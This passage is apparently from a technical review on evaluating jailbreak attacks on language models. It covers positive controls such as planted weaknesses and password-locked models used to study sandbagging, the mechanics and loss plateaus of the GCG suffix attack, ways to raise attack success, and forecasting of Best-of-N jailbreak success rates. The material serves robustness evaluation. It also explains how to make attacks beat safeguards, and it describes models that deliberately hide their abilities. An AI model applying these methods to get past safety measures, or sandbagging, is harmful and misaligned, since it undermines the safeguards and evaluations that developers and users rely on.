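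Kim and colleagues generated 3,552 questions containing the word, on 17 topics from sports to fairy tales, and held back 285 for testing. Before fine-tuning on this task, three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama-IT, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat) avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one without the word. Afterwards, all three avoided it on 100% of the questions.

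GCG suffixes broke all three. The fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

The models then underwent adversarial training on questions with GCG suffixes attached. They again scored 100% against new suffixes, but those suffixes had been optimized on the fine-tuned models from before the adversarial training. An evaluation that stopped here would have reported complete success. When Kim and colleagues optimized new suffixes against the final models, the safeguard mostly failed.

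| Model | Search on the unprotected model | Search after fine-tuning | Search after adversarial training | Word avoided in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps, from a handwritten start | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps, without the chat template | 7.7% |

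The step counts after fine-tuning are averages over 30 suffixes, while the other step counts are for the single best suffix, so small differences between columns mean little. But for Llama-IT, the successful search after adversarial training used a suffix 15 times as long and took 23 times as many steps as the search on the unprotected model. An evaluator who had checked the attack on the unprotected model and kept those settings would probably have concluded that the safeguard worked.

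The starting point mattered too. GCG usually begins from a row of exclamation marks, but for the fine-tuned Llama-2-chat, Kim and colleagues began from phrases they had found by hand.

After adversarial training, Llama-2-chat resisted every attack Kim and colleagues tried in its normal chat format, including a 3,000-step search from a handwritten start. The closest it came to failing was writing the forbidden word with odd capitalization, which did not count. GCG worked only after they removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Anyone running the model themselves can remove the template, but ordinary chatbot users cannot.

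The researchers also added three input-based safeguards to the fine-tuned models. One paraphrased each question with another language model, one rejected text that looked statistically unusual, and one put examples of refusals in the prompt. Against the existing suffixes, the first two scored at least 99.6% on all three models, and the third scored 100% on Vicuna but failed on the other two. Attacks adapted to each safeguard lowered the scores to between 0% and 37.5%. For Vicuna with refusal examples in its prompt, they started GCG from a suffix that already worked without the examples, which lowered the score to 6.7%.

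Adversarial training also made the fine-tuned models fail more often in French, a drawback the suffix tests did not detect. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and checked for the French word "violet." Before adversarial training, the models avoided it at least 98% of the time. Afterward, they avoided it 68.1%, 24.6% and 73.3% of the time.

The Purple Problem does not guarantee in advance that a solution exists, unlike the controls built by brute force. Nobody knew that the adversarially trained Vicuna could be broken until GCG broke it. Once a working suffix is known, the model can serve as a positive control for other attacks whose search space includes that suffix. An attack limited to 20 tokens could not have found a 100-token suffix, so its failure would not show that its search was poor.

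### Capabilities hidden behind a password

Fine-tuning attacks need another kind of control. If further training fails to bring out dangerous knowledge, the model may lack the knowledge or the training may have been inadequate. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations by hiding an ability they knew the model had. They trained it to imitate a strong model when a password appeared in the prompt and a much weaker one otherwise. The evaluator then fine-tunes the locked model without the password and compares the result with the locked model's performance when the password is present.

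On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model left performance below the level reached with the password, however many were used.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations, was less reliable. It recovered most of the ability to write and critique code, but did worse on math, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. The model already had the ability, so the shortfall came from the training method. A failed reinforcement-learning run on an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

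*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later used locked models in a more demanding test. One team trained models to underperform on certain tasks, and another tried to identify them. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration recovered the hidden performance of both locked models in the final game. Training the models not to refuse, which had worked in some earlier studies, recovered none of it.

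Some of the gains came from new learning rather than from recovering hidden abilities. One model with no hidden abilities improved by 10 percentage points on a science test. One password-locked model gained about 35 points on a test where the password restored only 13. An evaluator testing for hidden abilities therefore also needs a control model that has none.

### When the control is too easy or too hard

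The main objection to positive controls is that a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection about their own models, since a password lock can be a simple rule and the ability it hides may be easier to bring out than one hidden for other reasons. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward by fine-tuning. The researchers also call their models a poor fit for testing jailbreak prompts, because they made no special effort to make the lock resist such prompts.

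Later work supports the objection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, across 56 models and had an AI agent look for them. The agent's average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with most of the auditing tools than with ordinary chat alone.

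Testing on only one lock can mislead, because a method that succeeds on one may fail on another. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that recovered 99% of the hidden performance on a plain password lock. When the researchers added circuit breakers to the lock, the same method recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than before. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% on this lock.

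An easy control makes p too high in the formula above. Suppose an attack finds 95% of planted jailbreaks but only 30% of natural ones. If it fails, the probability that a jailbreak exists falls from 50% to 41%, not to the 5% implied by the planted rate. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on a model whose secret is easy to extract is poor evidence about more capable models.

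Failing a control is usually more informative than passing one, because an attack that misses an easy planted weakness can hardly be trusted to find a subtle one. But a control can be too hard. ARCA solved only 11.1% of the brute-force cases on GPT-2, yet it made the same model produce toxic text up to 84% of the time. The brute-force cases required very rare outputs, and toxic text may have been much easier to produce. Four of the improved attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined also failed their control, although they had broken the real defenses. A failed control undermines any claim of robustness based on the attack's failures, but not the evidence from its successes.

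Using controls that vary in difficulty is one way to deal with both problems. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 models with four kinds of lock, from a simple instruction to answer badly up to a password lock with circuit breakers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a password lock with and without circuit breakers.

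For image classifiers, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the control and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The evaluator then runs a random search on that version, and the attack fails the test if the random search does about as well. The same procedure would work for jailbreak attacks if the control uses planted token sequences, because the evaluator can adjust the difficulty by changing how many sequences work.

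## Loss plateaus in gradient-guided prompt search

GCG computes a loss at every step, so an evaluator can plot it and see when it stops falling. The curve may flatten because the attack has reached its limit or because the search is poor. The model can also still refuse when the loss is low.

### One step of GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. The attack's suffix, usually 20 tokens long, is meant to make the model open its answer with a compliant phrase, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, in the hope that the model will then keep complying. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be too easy, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word more likely.

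If x is the request with its suffix and t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the compliant opening, the target loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_T \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

A target token that the model is certain to produce adds nothing to the loss, and one with a probability of 5% adds about 3. Each token's probability is calculated as if the model had already written all the earlier target tokens. Researchers often divide the total loss by the number of target tokens, T, and report the mean.

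With the usual settings, one step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token went there.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 possible replacements.
3. Draw 512 of these at random and run the model on each resulting suffix to get its actual loss.
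4. Continue from the suffix with the lowest loss of the 512, even if it is worse than the current one.

A standard run repeats this 500 times, so it evaluates 256,000 suffixes. At the end, the attacker normally keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Small details of the search can greatly affect an attack's success rate. The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt, an older attack, is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries all its replacements there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2 produce exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of them and GCG on 57%, with the same number of evaluations per step. Someone testing Llama-2 with only AutoPrompt in 2023 would have thought it very resistant to this kind of attack.

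### Why the loss flattens

The gradient is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a token. GCG in effect relies on a linear approximation,

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g_i^{\top}(e_v - e_i)$$

where e_i is the embedding of the current token at position i, e_v is the embedding of the replacement, and g_i is the gradient at e_i. The approximation is good for small moves, but tokens can lie far apart in the embedding space. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, compared the predicted ranking of GCG's candidates with the ranking by actual change in loss. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings, was 0.044. It rose to 0.285 when they penalized candidates that were far from the current token.

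*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related flaw. The product in the formula depends on both the direction and the length of a move, so a distant token only roughly in the right direction can outrank a closer one exactly in that direction.

Li and colleagues measured agreement only among tokens that the gradient had already picked out, so their result is little evidence of how well it picks them. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the gradient's suggestions with uniformly random ones on Llama 3 8B, and the random ones consistently did worst. The gradient seems to produce a somewhat better pool of candidates than chance but to give little help in choosing among them. That is probably enough early on, when many replacements lower the loss, but later so few do that a step can easily miss all of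 them.

GCG also tests only a small fraction of the possible replacements at each step. With Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 2.56 million single-token replacements, and GCG tries 512 of them, or one in 5,000. Several steps without progress therefore don't show that the suffix is even a local optimum. Some improvements may also require changing two tokens at once, as in the earlier two-word example. GCG can move away from a local optimum because it accepts the best candidate even when the loss goes up, but it keeps no record of the suffixes it has tried. In Li and colleagues' tests, about 6% of the suffixes it evaluated were repeats.

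*Claudini* (2026) gives an idea of how far above the attainable minimum loss a search can stop. It compares 33 published attacks, each given 10¹⁷ floating-point operations to find a 15-token input that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. This task is a positive control because the input has room for an instruction to repeat the target, so a good solution should exist. The researchers removed components specific to jailbreaking, such as handwritten templates and judges, to compare the searches alone.

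AI agents also designed new attacks. An agent read the code and results of earlier attacks, wrote a new search method, tested it, and repeated this about 100 times.

| Search method | Mean loss, five models | Mean loss, Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean loss, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 12.33 | 12.03 | 9.82 |
| GCG, default settings | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 |
| GCG, tuned settings | 3.26 | 5.32 | 3.05 |
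| I-GCG (a later variant), tuned settings | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| A leading agent-designed attack | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 |

On Qwen, default GCG ended with a loss of 7.62. One of the agents got 0.04 by putting the target into the starting input. The researchers left that attack out of the main comparison because it exploited the task instead of improving the search, but its result confirms that very low losses were possible.

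Tuning GCG's settings cut its average loss by about a quarter. The agent-designed attack did much better on average, yet on Llama-2 it did worse than GCG with default settings. So the best optimizer depends on the model, and an evaluator who sees a plateau with one optimizer should try at least one other before attributing the plateau to the model.

The agents made most of their progress by recombining published methods and tuning them. Their few new ideas were mostly ways to escape a plateau. One method replaced some tokens at random after a number of steps without improvement. Another ran the search until it converged, changed a few tokens, searched briefly again, and kept the result if it was better.

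The starting suffix and its length also affect where the loss levels off. In the Purple Problem experiments, a search starting from the usual row of exclamation marks, 20 tokens long, could have leveled off at a high loss on models that longer suffixes broke.

### Low loss without a jailbreak

A search that lowers the loss may still fail to produce a jailbreak. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested every candidate suffix the search had evaluated, not just the one it returned. Suffixes with a lower loss succeeded more often, but some with a very low loss failed, and at each step many with a higher loss succeeded. The suffix with the lowest loss succeeded on 20% of the 30 requests, while at least one candidate succeeded on 77%.

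The second figure comes from far more attempts, roughly 200,000 per request. If the judges had wrongly counted one refusal in 10,000 as a success, each request would have had about 20 false successes. But Liao and Sun counted a success only when a keyword rule and a classifier agreed, and seven of the 30 requests had no successes. False successes from plain refusals must therefore have been very rare, so most of the increase is probably real.

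Liao and Sun then looked at low-loss suffixes that had failed. Given the correct preceding tokens, the model ranked every target token except the first at or near the top of its list. It ranked the first much lower, so when it generated its own answer, it began with a refusal and continued refusing. Its nearly perfect predictions for the later tokens therefore had no effect.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, offer the same explanation, which they call token shift. In a pilot experiment, they ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, and measured the success rate of each. The most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss, either overall or among the 50 from the last step. For those last 50, this was true whether they judged responses by refusal keywords or with HarmBench's classifier. The experiment shows that loss and success diverge. It is weaker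 evidence that token shift is the cause, because it compares success with the overall loss rather than the loss on the first token.

An attack can also fail after the model writes the compliant opening. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and read all the responses. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, realistic and on topic. About 90% of attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but followed the opening with an incomplete or useless answer. As the loss fell, refusals became less common and useless answers more common, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

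To rule out a weak search as the cause, Zhu and colleagues prefilled the compliant opening, which is equivalent to a target loss of zero. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG. A better optimizer could not have fixed this, because it would still have been minimizing the wrong loss.

A safeguard may be built to exploit the gap between loss and attack success. *Snare* (2026) describes one that interferes with suffix searches. With more steps, an adaptive GCG attack's average loss kept falling, but its success rate stayed at 0%. Anyone relying on a convergence check would have run the attack for longer, probably to no effect. We can't tell from this result whether the safeguard is robust, since it might not stop an attack with a different objective.

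Loss tracks success much more closely when the target is the whole outcome rather than just its opening. *Claudini* also reports attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, with the "safe" verdict as the target. It gives detailed results for five attacks on 40 requests not used in development. Ranking these attacks by loss gives the same order as ranking them by success, from a loss of 0.23 and 80% success to a loss of 1.23 and 30% success. The best published attack succeeded on 47.5% of the requests.

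But the loss on the single request used for development was a misleading guide to how well the attacks worked on other requests. Three published attacks reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.03, while the two agent-designed attacks reached only 0.13 and 0.30. Yet the agent-designed attacks did far better on the other 40 requests.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the compliant opening has 20 tokens and that GCG lowers the mean loss from 2.40 to 0.20 over a run of 500 steps. In the last ten steps, the best loss so far falls by 0.01. The incomplete-optimization indicator compares this with the total fall:

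$$D = \frac{0.01}{2.40 - 0.20} \approx 0.45\%$$

This is below the 1% threshold, so the indicator shows convergence. The evaluator generates one answer using the final suffix and greedy decoding, gets a refusal, and records a failure.

A mean of 0.20 over 20 tokens is a total loss of 4.0. Suppose the first token accounts for 3.0 of that. Its probability is then

$$p(t_1 \mid x) = e^{-3.0} \approx 5\%$$

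The other 19 tokens share the remaining loss of 1.0, so each has a probability of about 95% given the tokens before it. With greedy decoding, the answer here begins with a refusal, so the model never reaches the 19 tokens that the search optimized well.

If the evaluator draws 50 answers at random instead, the probability that at least one begins with the compliant token is

$$1 - (1 - e^{-3.0})^{50} \approx 92\%$$

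Only about 37% of the answers that begin this way would complete the exact opening, since the other 19 tokens have a total loss of 1.0. This lowers the probability of getting the whole 20-token phrase at least once to about 60%, since its probability in a single answer is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. As the prefilling experiment showed, an answer that starts this way may still contain nothing harmful.

A second suffix could have the same total loss spread evenly, so that each target token has a loss of 0.20 and a probability of about 82%. Greedy decoding would then produce the whole opening, because every target token is the most likely one in its position. The two suffixes have the same mean loss and the same chance of producing the exact phrase in a random sample, but with greedy decoding the first always gets a refusal and the second always gets the compliant opening.

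### Checking the search

The example is a reason to log the loss of the first target token separately. If this loss is below about 0.69, the token has a probability of more than 50%, so greedy decoding will choose it. If it is well above 0.69 while the mean loss is low, a refusal under greedy decoding is weak evidence of how the model would respond to repeated attempts.

Fixing the problem is harder than detecting it. Liao and Sun gave the first few tokens more weight during the search, but many of the failures remained. Zhou and colleagues also gave more weight to early tokens and added a term that penalizes common refusal phrases.

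Evaluators should also test suffixes from the middle of the run. They can avoid judging hundreds of thousands of them by saving only the lowest-loss candidate from each step, as Liao and Sun did in another experiment, which optimized one suffix for many requests at once. The final suffix succeeded on 39% of 100 test requests, and at least one of the 257 saved suffixes succeeded on 94%. Some of that gain comes from having 257 attempts, so a fair comparison would also sample 257 responses per request with the final suffix.

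Intermediate suffixes are especially useful if the evaluator plans to try them on another model. In the original GCG experiments, the success rate on black-box models rose during the first half of the run, while the loss was dropping quickly. In the second half, the loss flattened and the success rate began to fall. Zou and colleagues saw this decline as a sign of overfitting to the models they had optimized against.

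A single run is a small sample of what GCG can find. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines more than 1,000 suffixes, each optimized for one request on Gemma 2. Most worked on over 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Some of this spread may be due to the different requests rather than chance, but it is wide enough that drawing a conclusion from one suffix is risky.

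Several short runs may also use compute better than one long run. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided the usual 500 steps into ten runs of 30 steps, then continued four of the resulting suffixes for 50 steps each. On Llama-2, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three seeds.

However, they also changed the rule for selecting suffixes, giving extra weight to requests where the loss was still high. The success rate was 55.0% when they used the new rule only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only to pick the final suffix. The gain therefore came from the combination, and these results don't show how much restarts would achieve with the ordinary loss.

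Evaluators should count restarts toward the total budget and check the results on new requests. After one agent in *Claudini* ran out of real improvements, it began searching over random seeds and starting from its best earlier suffix. This sharply lowered the loss on its development request but did not help on the other requests.

Varying the suffix length can show whether the loss has plateaued because the suffix is too short or because the target phrase is wrong. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens, which generally lowered the final loss. With the standard target phrase, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 26% on Llama-2 but only from 13% to 16% on Llama-3, and it fell slightly on Gemma-2. With a better target phrase, the longer suffix raised success on Llama-3 from 55% to 70%. If a longer suffix lowers the loss but doesn't raise the success rate, adding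 more tokens is unlikely to help until the objective changes.

Comparing the attack with a random search that uses the same compute shows whether the gradient helps. In the token-forcing comparison above, GCG's average loss was 4.43, against 12.33 for random search, so the gradient clearly helped. If the two methods reach about the same loss on a safeguard, the evaluator should suspect that the safeguard has made the gradient uninformative, much as some image defenses did.

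In a more specific version of this test, Geisler and colleagues replaced only the gradient's suggestions with random ones and chose among the candidates using an objective based on a judge's score. This beat standard GCG by a large margin. On that model, at least, the target loss limited the attack more than the quality of its gradients did.

### Changing the objective

The smallest change to the target is a different opening phrase. Llama-3 usually starts its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure." When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. The original plateau was high partly because the target used a phrase the model seldom produces.

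Their full method, AdvPrefix, selects openings separately for each model and request. It favors openings that are already fairly likely under the model and that tend to lead to a complete harmful answer when prefilled. The new openings raised GCG's success on Llama-3 from 13% to 55% when GCG generated a 20-token suffix, and from 14% to 80% when it generated the entire prompt. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select the openings and score the final answers, which could favor their method, but they found similar relative improvements with three other judges.

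A more thorough change is to drop the fixed phrase. Geisler and colleagues call the standard target loss inconsistent, because improving it does not necessarily make the attack more successful. In one of their examples, Gemma 1.1 7B had a probability of over 60% of starting with the target phrase, and then completed the answer harmlessly. They maximize the expected harm of the response instead:

$$\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

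Here y is a response drawn from the model and R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. The gradient cannot pass through the random choice of words, so they estimate it with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, which uses the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The attack compares up to four responses at each step: one that starts with the compliant phrase, a random sample, the greedy answer, and the most likely harmful answer it has found so far. It then makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The target thus adapts to the harmful answer the model is most likely to give.

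With the rest of GCG's settings unchanged, success on 200 HarmBench requests rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, it rose from 2% to 23%. Geisler and colleagues also report 50% against circuit breakers, but that figure isn't comparable with the 2% because it covers a subset of requests on which they had already broken the ordinary Llama 3, and they used the harmful answers from those attacks as starting targets.

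Each step of this attack takes longer than a step of standard GCG, so comparing the two at equal numbers of steps favors the new objective. Geisler and colleagues also compared them by running time, allowing standard GCG up to 5,000 steps. On Llama 3, the new objective still did better at most running times.

A bigger concern is that the GCG version used the same judge during the search and for the final score, so some of its successes may be harmless responses that the judge wrongly scored as harmful. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in a random sample, although the model with circuit breakers often began to stutter late in its answers. They also applied the objective to a version of PGD for text, using a different HarmBench judge during the search. The success rate still rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, so exploiting a single judge probably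 doesn't explain the whole improvement.

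## How attack success grows with repeated sampling

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. A model's response to the same prompt varies between runs, and small changes to the wording can change the outcome, so even an attack that doesn't search for better prompts may eventually succeed. An evaluator who allows one attempt per request may report a success rate far below what an attacker could reach with a thousand attempts.

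### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt on a given request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt includes everything random about the attack, such as the wording of the prompt and the model's response to it. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. ASR@N, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, is the average of this over requests:

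$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big]$$

The expectation 𝔼 averages over requests because p differs between them. For any single request, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If p is 5%, that probability is 36% after 20 attempts and 0.6% after 100.

The average ASR over many requests grows much more slowly. Suppose p is 50% for half the requests and 0.1% for the other half. ASR@10 is about 50%, because ten attempts succeed on nearly all the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones. The next 90 attempts add only about 4 percentage points, and ASR@1,000 is 82%. The formula for a single request, applied to the average p of 25%, would give 94% after ten attempts.

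An evaluator who has stored M attempts on a request, k of them successful, can estimate its success probability for any N up to M. The chance that a random selection of N of those attempts includes at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

Using the observed rate k/M as p gives a result that is too low on average. With one success in 100 attempts, it gives 39.5% at N = 50, while the formula above gives 50%.

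### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) built an attack entirely on repetition. They tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests, made by scrambling letters, changing capitalization and adding character noise. They stopped sampling a request when an automatic judge flagged a response as harmful, and people then checked the flagged responses.

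With 10,000 variations, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Against the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, the random variations reached a 52% success rate, compared with 9.6% for the original embedding attack.

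After the first 100 variations, the success rate had already reached 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where those 100 variations cost $9. On three models, the success rate from 500 varied attempts was 3.5 to 22 times the rate from 500 attempts with the unaltered request. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had worked, only about 20% of the responses were harmful. The attack had mostly found prompts with a moderate chance of success, so a single retest could easily have failed to reproduce a success.

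For most models, the results roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx k N^{-a}$$

where k and a are constants fitted for each model. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is approximately the share of requests still unbroken. Ten times as many attempts then divide that share by 10ᵃ.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, and 4.6 when they included similar attacks using images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

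Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained where such a curve comes from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent a if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of p across requests behaves like pᵃ⁻¹ near zero. Roughly, the requests still unbroken after N attempts are those with p below 1/N, and with this density their share is proportional to N⁻ᵃ.

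They checked this on the Best-of-N data. For each individual request, the failure probability fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Most models also had the necessary concentration of requests with a per-attempt success probability near zero. Llama 3 8B did not, because the attack could break every request within the budget, and attack success on it improved faster than any power law.

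This suggests forecasting from the distribution of p rather than from the curve. In tests on synthetic data, fitting the distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error in the exponent that fitting the curve did.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests. Beta distributions are a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, with two parameters, a and b. A smaller a means that more requests have a p very close to zero.

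The assumption gives an exact formula for ASR@N. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over the Beta density means computing

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,dp = \frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)}$$

where B is the Beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1. Therefore

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The approximation holds for large N and is again a power law, whose exponent is the first parameter of the Beta distribution.

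In an invented example with a = 0.5 and b = 20, the average p is 0.5/20.5, or 2.4%. The table compares this mix of requests with a set in which every request has a p of 2.4%.

| Attempts per request | ASR, p varies as Beta(0.5, 20) | ASR, p is 2.4% for every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 22% |
| 100 | 59% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |

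The curve for the mixed set rises more slowly as attempts increase because the remaining requests are harder. Among requests for which the first 100 attempts all fail, p follows a Beta(0.5, 120) distribution, with an average of 0.4%. Among those for which the first 1,000 all fail, the average is 0.05%.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know a and b. Feng and colleagues count the successes in n attempts on each request and choose the values of a and b that make those counts most likely. Their most accurate version then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only the exponent to extrapolate:

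$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

In the example, going from 59% at 100 attempts to 1,000 gives about 87%, against the exact 86%.

Tests of SABER on HarmBench covered three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that used each request's observed success rate as its per-attempt success probability was off by 12.04 points. The baseline treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so it tends to underestimate the risk. SABER's largest error was also an underestimate, with a prediction of 82.5% against a measured value of 88.6%.

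Success on the first attempt was a poor guide to how attacks ranked after many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, did better than random text variations on the first attempt. By 15 attempts, the random variations had overtaken it. After 1,000 attempts, the variations had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to the HarmBench classifier.

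### What no success in 100 attempts shows

Suppose all n attempts on a request fail. A one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is 2.95%. At that rate, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Even a rate of 0.1% would be dangerous if an attacker can easily make many attempts. At 0.1%, 100 attempts would all fail about 90% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 63%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes.

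Combining requests gives a tighter bound, but only on their average p. If 100 attempts on each of 100 requests all fail, the bound from those 10,000 failures is about 0.03%. One request could still have a p of nearly 3% if the others are close to zero.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and this assumption can fail unnoticed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this problem in their own tests. One of their attacks sent identical text each time, and the target used greedy decoding with a fixed random seed, so the 100 "attempts" were copies of one attempt, apart from small numerical differences in how the server processed them. Each response looked normal when read alone.

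They reran the experiments with random sampling and now recommend dividing the median number of distinct responses per request by N as a check. A value near 1 suggests that the attempts really differ. A low value is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

### Does the curve keep its shape?

Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 10,000 requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, and researchers disagree about what that shape is.

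Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe two regimes. Without an adversarial prompt, or with a weak one, the share of unbroken requests falls as a power law. With a strong one, such as a GCG suffix, it falls as

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}$$

where C, ν and μ are constants. If μ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually dominates and the remaining requests give way quickly. In their theory this happens when p has a floor, meaning that even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of a harmful response. If that minimum is p₀, then μ = −log(1 − p₀). A floor of 1% multiplies the unbroken share by about 0.00004 over 1,000 attempts, in addition to the power-law decline.

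In their experiments, the growth of attack success with repeated attempts clearly departed from a power law for Llama-3.2-3B but stayed close to one for a stronger GPT model. An evaluator who fits a power law to results from a weaker model could therefore badly underestimate how often a strong attack succeeds with more attempts.

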